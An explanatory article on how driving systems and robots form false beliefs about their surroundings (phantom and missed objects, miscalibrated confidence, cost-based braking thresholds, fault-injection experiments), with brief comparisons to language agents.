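# How autonomous vehicles, robots and language agents act on false beliefs

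## How a driving system or robot comes to act on a false belief

An automated driving system is the combination of sensors, computers and software that steers, accelerates and brakes a vehicle in place of a human driver. Delivery robots, warehouse robots and drones work on much the same principle. Each of these machines uses sensor data to compute a description of its surroundings many times a second, and acts on that description. A perception error is a mismatch between the description and what is really there. Such an error may cause a car to brake hard for a lorry that does not exist, or to keep driving towards a person in its path.

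*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) calls the description a world model. It typically contains a list of objects, with one entry for each nearby road user or other movable thing, and also covers the vehicle's own state.

### Belief in the functional sense

One defence of calling an entry in such a list a "belief" comes from functionalism, the view in philosophy of mind that a state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* compares this to a hard drive, which may be plastic or steel and is a hard drive because of how it exchanges data with a computer. The entry "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead" fits this view because camera and laser data cause it and, together with the goal of not hitting anyone, it causes braking.

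Belief here means an internal state that represents how the world is and guides action, whether or not the machine is conscious. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, notes that AI researchers already use less loaded words for such states, such as "models" for beliefs and "probabilities" for degrees of belief. He suggests that even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature as 60 degrees and has a goal of 70. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) likewise ascribes beliefs to AI systems without assuming they have minds. Some philosophers require more. Fred Dretske held that a system has beliefs only if it has an integrated set of representational systems, acquired partly through learning, though he regarded the exact boundary as a matter of terminology. Studying false beliefs in machines requires only a state that can be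 true or false and that affects what the machine does, and engineers can check for both.

*Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a more troublesome objection, that an AI system's outputs may not reflect any stable internal state that plays this role. It replies that training can produce such states as a by-product, because they help with the task. The objection is probably stronger for language agents (language models that act through tools such as a shell or a browser), because an observer often has little but text to go on. In a conventional driving system, the planner, the part that chooses what to do, reads the object list directly.

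### One scooter rider, seven stages

Suppose a driverless taxi is travelling at 50 km/h on a wet evening when a man on an electric scooter rolls off the kerb 40 metres ahead. At that speed, the taxi would cover the distance in just under three seconds. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) divides the conventional design into sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Perception involves three jobs (detection, classification and tracking), so information about the man passes through seven stages before the taxi brakes.

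A driving system or robot starts by sensing its surroundings. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes what each sensor contributes. Lidar measures three-dimensional shape by timing the return of laser pulses, cameras read signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar measures speed and works through rain, fog and dust. From a lidar return, the system learns little more than that something reflected the pulse, say, 40 metres away in a certain direction, and even that can be false. A lidar converts travel time into distance along the line on which it fired. If the pulse bounces off a shop window, strikes a parked car and returns by the same route, the lidar places a point behind the glass, where there may be nothing. In *Ghost-FWL*, Ikeda, Hara and colleagues (2026) recorded such "ghost" points at ten sites with a lot of glass and trained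 a network to remove them, which cut the false detections caused by ghost points about fiftyfold. They warn that more sensitive sensors make the problem worse, because such sensors also pick up weak secondary reflections.

Detection turns sensor measurements into a list of objects. A neural network scores each candidate object, and those above a cut-off, called the operating threshold, enter the list. Each entry represents the system's belief that an object of a certain size is at a certain place. If spray on the lens pushes the rider's score just below the threshold, the system leaves him off the list it passes to the planner.

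Classification gives the object a label. The man is upright and has no pedals, so the software could easily mislabel him as a pedestrian, which matters because people on foot rarely move at 20 km/h. Tracking then links detections from successive moments into one object with a history, which the software uses to calculate speed and heading. If the tracker mistakes the rider for a new object halfway across the lane, it loses that history and has to estimate his speed from scratch.

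Prediction extends the track a few seconds into the future. For example, the person may finish crossing or stop in the lane. The software may carry forward a probability for each possibility or only its best guess. *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving* (2019) draws the same distinction for a pedestrian who is standing still while the algorithm forms hypotheses about him. If the software passes on only its best guess, the later stages cannot take into account that another possibility was almost as likely.

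The planner picks a path and a speed that rely on a prediction such as "the gap behind him will be wide enough". The controller then converts the plan into steering angle and brake pressure, assuming the tyres grip as usual. On wet leaves that assumption is false too, so the taxi stops later than planned.

Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023), in *PEM*, compress all this into two equations. Let $W$ be the real objects around the vehicle and $E$ the perception error. The perceived world is then

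$$\tilde{W} = W + E$$

and the vehicle's response is

$$R = DP(W + E)$$

where $DP$, the driving policy, is whatever turns a perceived world into behaviour. The policy receives only the sum. It cannot subtract $E$, because nothing in the input marks which part is error. This is how one small mistake early in the chain, such as a misread traffic light in Kapse's example, can end in a collision several stages later. Even so, Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, observe that research on driving policies usually assumes ideal perception.

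The equations also show why an error's size is a poor guide to its importance. A wrong label on an obstacle does no harm if the vehicle stops for the obstacle anyway, but an error in position can be dangerous even when the vehicle detects the obstacle. Piazzoni and colleagues simulated a jaywalking pedestrian 500 times with the errors typical of one camera-only setup, and the vehicle came within a metre of the pedestrian in 99.2% of the runs. With lidar, it never came that close. The camera setup detected the pedestrian about as often as the lidar setup did, but it got the pedestrian's position wrong.

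The seven separate stages are a simplification of the systems now driving on public roads. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, has merged many small modules into fewer large models. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a design in which one component fuses the sensor data into objects and labels, along with learned numerical codes that have no plain-language meaning. Another component turns these into predictions and candidate trajectories, and a separate layer on board checks each trajectory. This design still produces explicit objects that can be inspected, but some of the end-to-end models that *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) surveys need not produce an object list.

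### Phantom objects, missed objects and confidence

A phantom object, or false positive, is an object the system reports that does not exist. A missed object, or false negative, is a real object that the system fails to report or temporarily drops. Lowering the operating threshold produces more phantoms but fewer misses, and raising it does the opposite. Taş and Stiller (2020), in *Tackling Existence Probabilities of Objects with Motion Planning for Automated Urban Driving*, report that the software that merges the sensors' data tends to err towards phantoms because a miss can have such severe consequences.

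That safety margin may not hold in new surroundings, because developers tune thresholds on data that resemble the training data and then keep them fixed. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews a study in which a detector was trained on one collection of street images and tested on another. Most of the detector's errors were missed objects.

A detector gives each object it reports a confidence score, and it is well calibrated if those scores match how often the objects are real. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk, 2025) gives the standard example of a well-calibrated detector, which reports 100 objects at 70% confidence each, 70 of them real. A detector that reports 100 objects at 90% confidence when only 60 are real is overconfident. Its scores imply 10 false detections, but there are 40, and a planner that brakes only for objects scored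 above 85% would brake for all 40.

A well-calibrated score can still fail to distinguish real objects from phantoms, though. The first detector gives the 70 real objects and the 30 phantoms the same score. Good calibration is also uncommon. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), detectors built on deep neural networks are miscalibrated on both familiar and unfamiliar data. Riedlinger and colleagues attribute much of this to training, which rewards the right answer but does little to make the probabilities correct, so scores drift towards the extremes. Developers can correct the scores afterwards, but this does not improve the detector's perception. In a test on foggy street scenes that *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* also covers, recalibration improved the scores, but the fog still made the detector worse at locating objects.

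Missed objects are a harder problem than phantom ones. A phantom object comes with a confidence score, so a careful planner could discount it. But when an ordinary detector finds nothing on a stretch of road, it gives no probability that the road is clear, and "no object" tends to be treated as "safe". Riedlinger and colleagues built a detector that does estimate the probability that a chosen region is empty, and they describe the lack of such methods as a major safety gap. A planner can use uncertainty only if the perception system reports it, and the estimates need to be accurate. In *The Impact of Class Uncertainty Propagation in Perception-Based Motion Planning*, Shah, Ivanovic and colleagues (2026) caution that planners designed to use uncertainty may be sensitive to miscalibration.

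### Five kinds of false belief

Existence is only one of the things a vehicle can be wrong about. The invented cases below separate five.

| The belief concerns | What the system holds | What is the case | What the vehicle does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether something exists | A lorry is standing in the lane | A steel bridge is reflecting the radar beam | Brakes hard on an empty motorway |
| What it is | A litter bin is at the kerb | A child is crouching to tie a shoe | Passes close by at full speed |
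| How it will move | A van will wait at the junction | The van's driver has not looked and pulls out | Keeps its speed, then brakes too late |
| How much harm hitting it would do | An empty cardboard box is on the road | The box is full of floor tiles | Drives into it |
| What state the vehicle itself is in | The vehicle is in the middle of its lane | Its position estimate slipped by a metre in a tunnel | Steers over the line |

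Errors about an object's position or speed belong in the same category as the van example, because they make the system mispredict where the object will be in two seconds.

Researchers' lists are shorter. Hoss and colleagues distinguish uncertainty about existence, classification and state (an object's speed, for instance). Taş and Stiller list existence, prediction and pose, where pose includes the vehicle's own position and velocity. Neither list includes harm, perhaps because harm looks more like a judgement than a perception. Yet a driving system has to estimate harm and can get it wrong. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), a car hit a utility pole in an alley, a type of collision that could occur when the perception system had given the pole a "low damage score". Driving systems can also misjudge motion. A car run by the robotaxi company Cruise hit the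 back of an articulated bus because, according to Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), the software assumed that the bus's hidden front half was still moving forward.

Unlike other false beliefs, one about the vehicle's own state can displace everything at once. A taxi that has misjudged its own position may measure its distance to every car and kerb correctly and still place all of them wrongly on its map, so a test that only checks those distances would find no fault. Glass can cause this too, because it produces ghost points that corrupt the maps a machine uses to locate itself. When Ikeda and colleagues removed these points, the error in the machine's estimated path fell by up to 66%.

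### What the records make possible

A driving system can record its sensor data, object list and brake commands with timestamps from the same clock, whereas a human driver who braked for nothing can only report what they thought they saw. Engineers can replay the recorded data through the same perception software, or a different version of it, to see how the false belief forms. Piazzoni and colleagues did this by running 1,000 street scenes, each 20 seconds long, through the open-source driving software Apollo.

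Researchers can also often establish afterwards what was really there. Piazzoni and colleagues compared Apollo's object lists, sampled twice a second, with annotations of the objects actually present. Ikeda and colleagues used a detailed map from a second scanner to decide which laser points were ghosts. The number of errors found depends partly on the matching rule. Piazzoni and colleagues allowed a reported object to match a real one up to ten metres away, and a stricter rule would have produced more phantoms and more misses from the same recordings. Waymo compares replay to stepping into a video, because the recorded traffic doesn't react to what the vehicle now does. Finding out what would have happened if the car had braked earlier requires a simulation in which the other road users respond.

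The third advantage is that the action is physical, so its timing and strength can be measured. Braking at 2 metres per second squared is a mild response and braking at 8 is an emergency stop, and the log shows when each began and how long it lasted. Error rates don't include how the car responds. Two cars might each report one phantom lorry per thousand kilometres, but one eases off the accelerator until the next few sensor readings show whether the lorry is real, while the other brakes to a stop in front of a following van. Their perception is equally good, but only the second car is dangerous. Taş and Stiller found that conventional planners behave like the second car. They brake or swerve for a phantom close ahead however unlikely it is to exist, although a doubtful object of this kind typically disappears from the list of detected objects within half a second.

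To evaluate a system, one needs to know how often it is wrong, how strongly it acts when it is wrong, and whether acting that strongly was reasonable given the evidence it had. Whether braking was reasonable depends on how much harm a needless stop does compared with a collision. This comparison sets the action threshold, the probability of a hazard above which braking is the better choice. It also lets an observer infer an implied confidence from the braking, which is the range of probabilities that would have made it reasonable.

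## How sure a system should be before it acts

A driving system often has to decide whether to brake before it can be sure that anything is there. It can make two mistakes, and they rarely cost the same. Let $C_F$ be the cost of braking for nothing, $C_M$ the cost of not braking for a real object, and $p$ the probability that the object is real. If the right choice costs nothing, braking has an expected cost of $(1-p)C_F$ and driving on has an expected cost of $pC_M$. Braking is the cheaper choice when

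$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

The fraction on the right is the action threshold. If a needless stop does 10 units of harm and a collision does 1,000, the threshold is 10/1,010, or about 0.0099, so the car should brake for an object that has a 1% chance of being real. A car that brakes at exactly the threshold makes 100 needless stops for every necessary one, and those 100 stops together do as much harm as the collision that the necessary one prevents.

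Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives the rule for any choice between two classes and points out that it can be right to act on the less likely possibility. For example, a bank may sensibly refuse a large card payment that is probably legitimate. The threshold depends only on how bad one error is relative to the other, so errors rated 1 and 100 give the same threshold as errors rated 10 and 1,000. *Optimal Alarms for Vehicular Collision Detection* (2017) gives an example in which an unnoticed collision is ten times as bad as a false alarm, so the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. The threshold can also exceed one half, as it can in *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), which applies the rule to donated kidneys. An allocation system either keeps a kidney in the normal order of offers or routes it out of order. If wrongly routing it out of order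 is half as bad as wrongly keeping it in, the system should keep it in only when the probability that it belongs there is at least two thirds.

In practice, a hard stop carries a penalty even when the object is real. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, use an example in which hitting a traffic cone has a penalty of 10 and braking hard has a penalty of 5, wherever the cone is. Elkan's general version of the rule accounts for this by counting only the extra penalty of each mistake over the right choice. That is 5 for a needless stop and 10 − 5 = 5 for hitting the cone, so the threshold is 50%, not the 33% that the simple formula gives. The correction hardly matters when a collision has a penalty of 1,000 and a stop has a penalty of 10, because the threshold moves only from 0.99% to 1%.

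### When the estimate is wrong

The formula uses the true probability, but the system has only its own estimate. Suppose it estimates 0.005 for objects that turn out to be real 2% of the time. Since 0.005 is below the threshold, the car drives on, with an expected loss of 0.02 × 1,000 = 20. Braking would have had an expected loss of 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. An overestimate can be harmless. If the system estimated 0.2 for the same objects, the car would brake, which is the right choice at 2% too. Miscalibration changes the decision only when the estimate and the true probability are on opposite sides of the threshold.

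The probability threshold for emergency braking is close to zero, where calibration is hard to check. If a system gives each of 1,000 objects a 0.5% probability of being real, about 5 should be real, but about 20 will be if the true rate is 2%. With only 100 such objects, an engineer would expect at most one real object in the first case and two in the second, which is too small a difference to tell the cases apart.

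### Phantoms and delay

On these numbers a car should brake very readily, but designers of emergency braking have tended to do the opposite. *Vision Zero* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2018), a proposal from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, explains that manufacturers tune these systems to react extremely rarely to objects that aren't there, because a sudden hard stop is dangerous. As a result, the systems miss more real objects.

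Phantoms are also more frequent than a low error rate suggests. At ten frames a second, a system processes 36,000 frames an hour, so one phantom per 10,000 frames means 3.6 an hour. For trains, *Mainline Automatic Train Horn and Brake Performance Metric* (2023) cites a suggested limit of one false emergency braking per 10,000 hours. It allows a much looser limit for the horn, since a needless blast disturbs people nearby but does not block the line.

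A common remedy is to wait for confirmation. The tracker in *3D Multi-Object Tracking* (2019), for instance, accepts a new object only after matching it over a set number of consecutive frames. If errors in different frames are independent, the chance of a phantom in three frames in a row is $(10^{-4})^3 = 10^{-12}$, or about one phantom every 28 million hours. But the third frame arrives 0.2 seconds after the first, and at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) the car travels 4 metres in that time. If braking at 8 metres per second squared from the first frame would only just have stopped the car before a real obstacle, it now hits the obstacle at 29 km/h.

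Real errors are not independent, so the rule achieves much less than this. The error model by Piazzoni and colleagues, described in the previous section, treats detection as a Markov chain, in which the chance of detecting an object depends on whether the system detected it in the previous frame. Suppose phantoms behave similarly, and each has an 80% chance of persisting into the next frame. A phantom then lasts five frames on average, and the same 3.6 phantom frames an hour come from 0.72 separate phantoms. Of these, 64% last at least three frames, so the three-frame rule still lets through roughly one phantom every two hours.

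Phantom detections persist when whatever causes them persists. Ikeda and colleagues show a detector reporting a person behind a glass wall where there was only a reflection, and the next laser sweep will usually produce the same reflection. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) found that camera-based detectors reported more phantom pedestrians at greater distances, and that one lidar detector's phantoms varied with temperature and between districts of Singapore. Rain can also disturb many frames in a row. For this reason, *The missing link* (2021), which develops a safety argument for perception software, requires a separate formula for each condition, such as rain, to link single-frame error rates to the rate of error sequences, instead of simply multiplying the single-frame rates.

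A detector's misses also tend to occur in consecutive frames. In simulations of a car following another vehicle, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that increasing the share of frames in which the vehicle was detected prevented more collisions only until that share reached about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much larger effect. Confirmation rules can lengthen these gaps, because software may treat a reappearing object as new and must then confirm it again. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), braking after such gaps began 0.6 seconds late on average.

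Pan, Nenchev and colleagues (2026), in *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety*, simulated a backup brake to measure how often it braked unnecessarily and how often it failed to brake when a collision was avoidable. The system checks lidar scans ten times a second and usually needs two or three in a row to indicate danger before it stops the car. When a small target crossed the car's path, the system braked in only 1.12% of the runs in which no collision was coming, but it gave no brake command in 24.2% of the avoidable collisions. A target that appears suddenly leaves little time for confirmation, and when the system did brake in the crossing runs, the command came on average 0.35 seconds before the impact it was meant to prevent. When the danger was a braking car ahead that the system had tracked from the start, it missed only 75 of 140,292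 avoidable collisions. Pan and colleagues accept the misses in the crossing runs because they expect the main driving system to deal with any crossing it can see in time.

Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, faced the same trade-off when they tuned a brake on recordings of simulated drives. Early versions often braked for cars parked at the kerb because the detector's boxes around them extended into the planned path. Trimming the boxes and narrowing the corridor checked for obstacles reduced this braking but had a drawback.

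| Trimmed from each side of the box | Half-width of the corridor | Braked at least 1 second before impact (of 41 frontal collisions) | Braked in drives without incident (of 62) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.6 m | 36 | 38 |
| 15% | 1.45 m | 34 | 24 |
| 15% | 1.3 m | 32 | 22 |
| 30% (the version they used) | 1.3 m | 29 | 19 |
| 30%, with a less sensitive trigger | 1.3 m | 24 | 15 |

The loosest setting also required fewer detections before braking. Tightening it slightly prevented needless braking on 14 uneventful drives and lost only two timely brakings. At the strict end, tightening prevented needless braking on four more drives but lost five timely brakings. On real roads, uneventful drives outnumber collisions by far more than 62 to 41, so each tightening would prevent many more needless stops for every timely one it lost.

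### What an action implies about confidence

An observer who knows how much harm each mistake would do can work backwards from an action to its implied confidence, the range of probabilities that would make the action reasonable. If a needless emergency stop does 10 units of harm and hitting a real object does 1,000, stopping is reasonable whenever the object is at least 0.99% likely to be real, so a stop doesn't show that the system was sure. Driving on implies a much stronger belief, because it is reasonable only if the road is at least 99% likely to be clear.

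This inference fails if the observer does not know how the planner weighs harm. Suppose a car drives on towards a person. It may have put the chance that anyone was there at 0.1% and the harm of a collision at 1,000. Or it may have put the chance at 2% but the harm at only 400, which raises the threshold to 10/410, or 2.4%. The car does the same thing whether it holds a confident false belief, as in the first case, or gives too little weight to harm, as in the second. From the collision alone, an observer might well have concluded that the Waymo car had failed to detect the utility pole, not that it had underrated the damage.

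A fixed rule can also keep a system from acting on what it believes, as when the software in an Uber test car suppressed braking for one second after recognising an emergency. A perception error can also affect the planner without changing what the car does. Li and Yang describe a car that passes between two phantom cones on the path it would have taken anyway, although the phantoms changed the costs its planner computed. They therefore judge perception errors by their effect on the planner's own utilities.

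Logs can resolve much of the ambiguity if they include both the reported probability and the penalties the planner assigns to different outcomes. Without such logs, an investigator can test the car with different objects. If perception gives a pedestrian and an empty box the same probability and the car brakes only for the pedestrian, the difference probably comes from the penalties. However, many planners treat every listed object as certain and never compare a probability with a threshold. Implied confidence can still be used to judge the actions of such a planner, but it does not correspond to any number inside the machine.

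### Slowing down and looking again

A car can usually do something between braking hard and driving on, such as easing off the accelerator. Suppose the harm from easing off is 1 if nothing is there and 300 if the object is real, which is less than the harm from driving on because the car hits the object more slowly or has more time to stop. Each of the three actions then has the lowest expected harm over its own range of probabilities that the object is real.

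| Action | Cost if nothing is there | Cost if the object is real | Cheapest when the probability is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 0 | 1,000 | below 0.14% |
| Ease off | 1 | 300 | 0.14% to 2.9% |
| Brake hard | 10 | 0 | above 2.9% |

The middle option also limits the damage from miscalibration. The system that reported 0.5% when the true probability was 2% would now ease off instead of driving on. Its expected loss would be about 7, compared with 20 for driving on and 9.8 for braking hard.

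Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues build their proposal on this point. They write that existing emergency brakes act only when the predicted time to collision is very short. If a car travelling at 10 metres per second follows one travelling at 9.99, the gap closes so slowly that a two-second trigger would not fire until they were 2 centimetres apart. Their system would instead start braking gently as soon as the following distance became unsafe. Because a phantom obstacle would then cause only a mild slowdown, designers could accept more phantoms in exchange for fewer missed obstacles, and could leave the system on at high speed. They estimate, based on assumptions about sensing rather than a road trial, that this would eliminate about 99% of front-to-rear crashes.

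Slowing down also gives a system time to look again. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), a well-known medical paper, analyzes when a second look is worthwhile. It derives two thresholds for the probability that a patient has a suspected disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and order a test first if it is in between.

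The same reasoning applies to a car. Suppose it detects an object that has a 2% chance of being real, and braking at once has an expected loss of 9.8. Waiting another 0.2 seconds would show whether the object is real, but braking that late for a real object would result in a loss of 100. The expected loss from waiting is then 0.02 × 100 = 2, which is 7.8 less than from braking at once, so the car should wait. Closer to the object, braking late might result in a loss of 600. The expected loss from waiting would then be 12, and the car should brake at once.

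Looking again before acting is worthwhile only if it could change the decision. If the suspected object is a reflection that will look just as solid in the next two frames, waiting for those frames only delays the braking and raises the expected loss from 9.8 to 11.8. When more frames from the same camera wouldn't help, a reading from a different sensor or angle may still be worth waiting for.

A car makes many such choices in succession, and each affects what it can see next. The standard model for this is the partially observable Markov decision process. "Partially observable" means that the system receives observations that depend on the true state of the world but never sees the state itself. The model lists the possible states, actions and observations. It gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, the probability of each observation, and a reward or penalty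 for each action in each state. A discount factor usually gives later rewards less weight.

The system keeps a belief state, which in the standard version is a probability for every possible state, and updates it after each observation. Suppose it puts the chance that a person is stepping out from behind a van at 2%. Its detector fires in 90% of frames with a person there and 1% of frames without one. One detection raises the belief to about 65%, while one frame without a detection lowers it to about 0.2%. If the frames were independent, a second detection would raise the belief from 65% to over 99%. If both detections could come from the same reflection, a model that ignores this will be badly overconfident.

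The planner scores each action by adding its immediate penalty to the expected penalty from what would follow each possible observation. It needs no special rule for looking again, because these scores already lead it to slow down or edge forward to see past the van whenever the information is worth more than the delay. Scoring actions this way takes a lot of computation because the number of possible futures grows very quickly with each further step, so practical planners have to approximate.

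*LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations* (Lin, Ning and colleagues, 2025) describes language agents with the same model. There, the belief state is the agent's internal understanding of its environment, which it updates from its memory, its last action, the reward and the new observation. This understanding may contain no probabilities, and then the agent has nothing to compare with a threshold.

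### Disputed costs, unreliable scores and unlisted hazards

The formula gives a precise threshold only if someone puts a number on the harm from each kind of error, and people disagree about those numbers. If a needless stop is still rated 10, rating a collision at 100 puts the threshold at 9%, and rating it at 100,000 puts it at 0.01%. The harm from a needless stop also varies. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, calculated that at 130 km/h a phantom lasting one second can cause a severe crash only if the vehicle behind is less than 20 metres away. A suitable threshold may therefore depend on what is behind the car as well as what is in front. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, measure the harm from a phantom by how much speed the car loses because of it.

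The choice of penalties for different errors can also decide what counts as an improvement. In simulations by Hiratsuka and colleagues, adding the emergency brake cut the number of scenes with an at-fault collision from an average of 34 to 11 out of 150. In the first set of runs, scenes in which another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. The competition's scoring did not treat these rear-end collisions as the car's fault, so it rewarded a readiness to brake that Hiratsuka and colleagues call a serious hazard in real traffic.

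Any cut-off on a calibrated probability implies how bad a needless action is relative to a failure to act, even if the designers never specified this. Braking only when a collision is more than 85% likely implies that a needless stop is nearly six times as bad as a collision. The tracker in *Probabilistic 3D Multi-Modal, Multi-Object Tracking for Autonomous Driving* (2020) starts following an object when a learned score exceeds 0.5, which would be the right cut-off for braking only if both mistakes were equally bad. *OmniTrack++* (2025) also found the best results at about 0.5, using a measure of tracking quality that doesn't account for harm. It reports that a much higher cut-off delays new tracks and causes early misses.

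Another objection is that detector scores are often not probabilities. *Radar Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking* (2026) tested a camera check that confirms obstacles found by radar, using the same cut-off by day and in the evening. By day, about 77% of its confirmations were correct. In the evening, when street lights and reflective surfaces confused the camera, only 27% were. Some of the drop may reflect differences in how many real obstacles each session contained, but either way, a score just above the cut-off did not indicate the same probability of a real obstacle in the evening as it did by day.

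The make-up of the training data can distort scores in the same way. Suppose half of a detector's training images show a hazard, but only one road scene in 1,000 does. If hazards look the same in both settings, Elkan's formula converts a reported 90%, or odds of 9 to 1, into odds of 9 to 999 on the road. That is about 0.9%, just below the threshold for braking. When scores rank objects correctly but are too extreme, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the desired probability. Conformal prediction uses past errors to build sets that contain the truth at a chosen rate, and it works even when the scores are not probabilities.

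Neither remedy helps with a hazard that the model does not contain. The detector that Hiratsuka and colleagues used passes only seven classes to the brake: people, bicycles, cars, motorcycles, buses, trains and trucks. A fallen tree is not in any of these classes, so the brake has no probability to compare with a threshold, however low. The system built by Pan and colleagues avoids this gap because it reacts to any sufficiently large group of lidar points in the car's path without classifying it, but it does not react to anything outside that path. Restricting the search area can make a system miss obstacles. After Hiratsuka and colleagues narrowed their corridor to prevent needless braking, 12 at-fault collisions remained in one set of runs. In six of them, the obstacle was about 2 metres to the side and entered the corridor too late or not at all.

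A designer could add a catch-all entry for "something else", but it helps only if its probability rises when something unfamiliar is there. With penalties of 10 and 1,000, the car would brake all the time if the probability were fixed at 2%, and the entry would never make it brake if the probability were fixed at 0.5%. Raising the probability at the right time requires a perception system that can detect when something is unfamiliar.

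## Experiments that feed driving systems phantom and missing objects

In fault injection, researchers simulate the same drive repeatedly, both with the normal object list and with a real object deleted or a phantom added. Since nothing else differs between the two sets of runs, any difference in the car's behaviour beyond chance comes from the error. Road logs don't allow this comparison because they record only what the car did after an error, not what it would have done without one.

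### A car that vanishes and a car that isn't there

*Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, a simulation study from December 2025, tested two common safety functions. Adaptive cruise control kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the vehicle ahead. Automatic emergency braking calculated the time to collision by dividing the distance to the nearest obstacle by the closing speed, and braked hard if that time fell below 1.2 seconds. In 120 highway runs without inserted errors, the car never hit the vehicle it was following.

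When the car stopped detecting that vehicle for more than 0.4 seconds, 27.3% of highway runs ended in a collision. Braking began an average of 0.6 seconds after the true distance required it, and at 100 km/h a car covers about 17 metres in that time. The collisions happened after the vehicle had reappeared, because the controller treated it as a new vehicle. Collisions were rarer in stop-and-go traffic, but the car came within a metre of an obstacle in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% normally.

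A phantom object on the highway set off emergency braking in 41.8% of runs, and in nearly three quarters of those cases the phantom had lasted less than 0.3 seconds. The study reports no collisions from phantoms, but in 38.7% of the affected runs the headway dropped below 1.2 seconds just after the braking, which makes a rear-end crash more likely. Owners of production cars have complained about sudden braking of this kind.

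Subtler errors also had large effects. When perception placed obstacles 20% too far away, the car braked an average of half a second late on the highway, almost as late as when the vehicle ahead vanished from perception. When an object flickered in and out of successive frames, the car alternated between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs.

The controllers were deliberately simple. They followed fixed rules based on an object's position and relative speed, and kept no record of objects that had just disappeared. A planner built on the assumption that vehicles do not vanish from a motorway in half a second would probably have kept its distance, so the 27.3% figure applies to this controller, not to automated vehicles in general. A crude remedy, slowing down whenever detections became unstable, cut highway collisions to 9.4% and lengthened journeys by 6.8%. Requiring detection in three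 consecutive frames before emergency braking prevented 63.7% of the needless stops.

Some of the study's numbers conflict. It reports that emergency braking without inserted errors never exceeded 6 metres per second squared, but later reports that 4.8% of such braking exceeded 6.5. The direction of its results is more reliable than the exact percentages.

### Six errors at one junction

In *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles*, Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of error in 18,356 simulated runs. The car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five vehicles with right of way approached at up to 54 km/h. Its simple controller predicted the gaps in the traffic, chose the nearest one the car could reach, and adjusted the car's speed to arrive in the middle of it. About 1% of the runs without an inserted error ended in a collision.

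| Inserted error | What changed in the car's picture of the traffic | Odds of a collision, as a multiple of the odds without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | One approaching vehicle disappeared | 5.20 |
| Blind region | Every vehicle in a sector 40 to 60 degrees wide disappeared | 4.92 |
| Angular drift | Vehicles appeared 5 to 25 degrees out of place | 2.52 |
| Phantom object | A vehicle appeared that did not exist | 2.23 |
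| Delay | Information arrived about 0.3 or 0.6 seconds late | 1.81 |
| Distance error | Every vehicle appeared nearer or farther by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Missed objects were the most dangerous errors, but phantom objects more than doubled the odds of hitting a real vehicle. This may be because a car avoiding an imaginary vehicle gives up a safe gap for a tighter one.

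These multiples understate the effect of an error when it occurs. In half of the test conditions, the software used a random draw at the start of each run to determine whether to insert the error, with a probability between 1% and 50%. The average was 18%, so about four in five of those runs contained no inserted error. The six error types can still be compared fairly because each had the same mix of probabilities. In the other half of the conditions, the error switched on and off at random about every 15 milliseconds, which natural errors rarely do.

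### How closely inserted errors resemble natural ones

Both experiments altered the output of perception without simulating what caused the sensor error. In a real vehicle, a false reading must pass through several stages before it affects the plan, and research on deliberate deception shows that it often fails to do so. An attacker may try to make a vehicle detect an object that isn't there, miss a real one or misjudge an object's position. The lidar study imitated the effects of such attacks. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 121 papers on such attacks against cars, ground robots and drones, and concluded that fooling one component does not necessarily harm the whole system.

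The software that combines sensor data may discard a false reading that another sensor contradicts, or the error may be too brief or too far away to matter. Later stages can also make an error worse. Tracking can join patchy false detections into one continuous object, and prediction can make a distant phantom seem about to collide with the vehicle. An experiment that writes a phantom straight into the object list skips some or all of these stages, so it shows how the planner would respond to the phantom but not how likely the phantom is to reach it.

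Perception error models are meant to make inserted errors more realistic. Researchers compare a real perception system's output with what was actually there, then fit a statistical model that produces similar errors. Piazzoni and colleagues divided the area around the car into sectors 30 degrees wide and rings 10 metres deep, and distinguished four levels of visibility in each zone. Their model has seven parameters for each combination of zone and visibility. Two give the chance of detecting an object, depending on whether the system detected it in the previous frame, and the other five describe errors in the object's measured distance and direction. Where a zone has little data, the model uses information from neighbouring zones.

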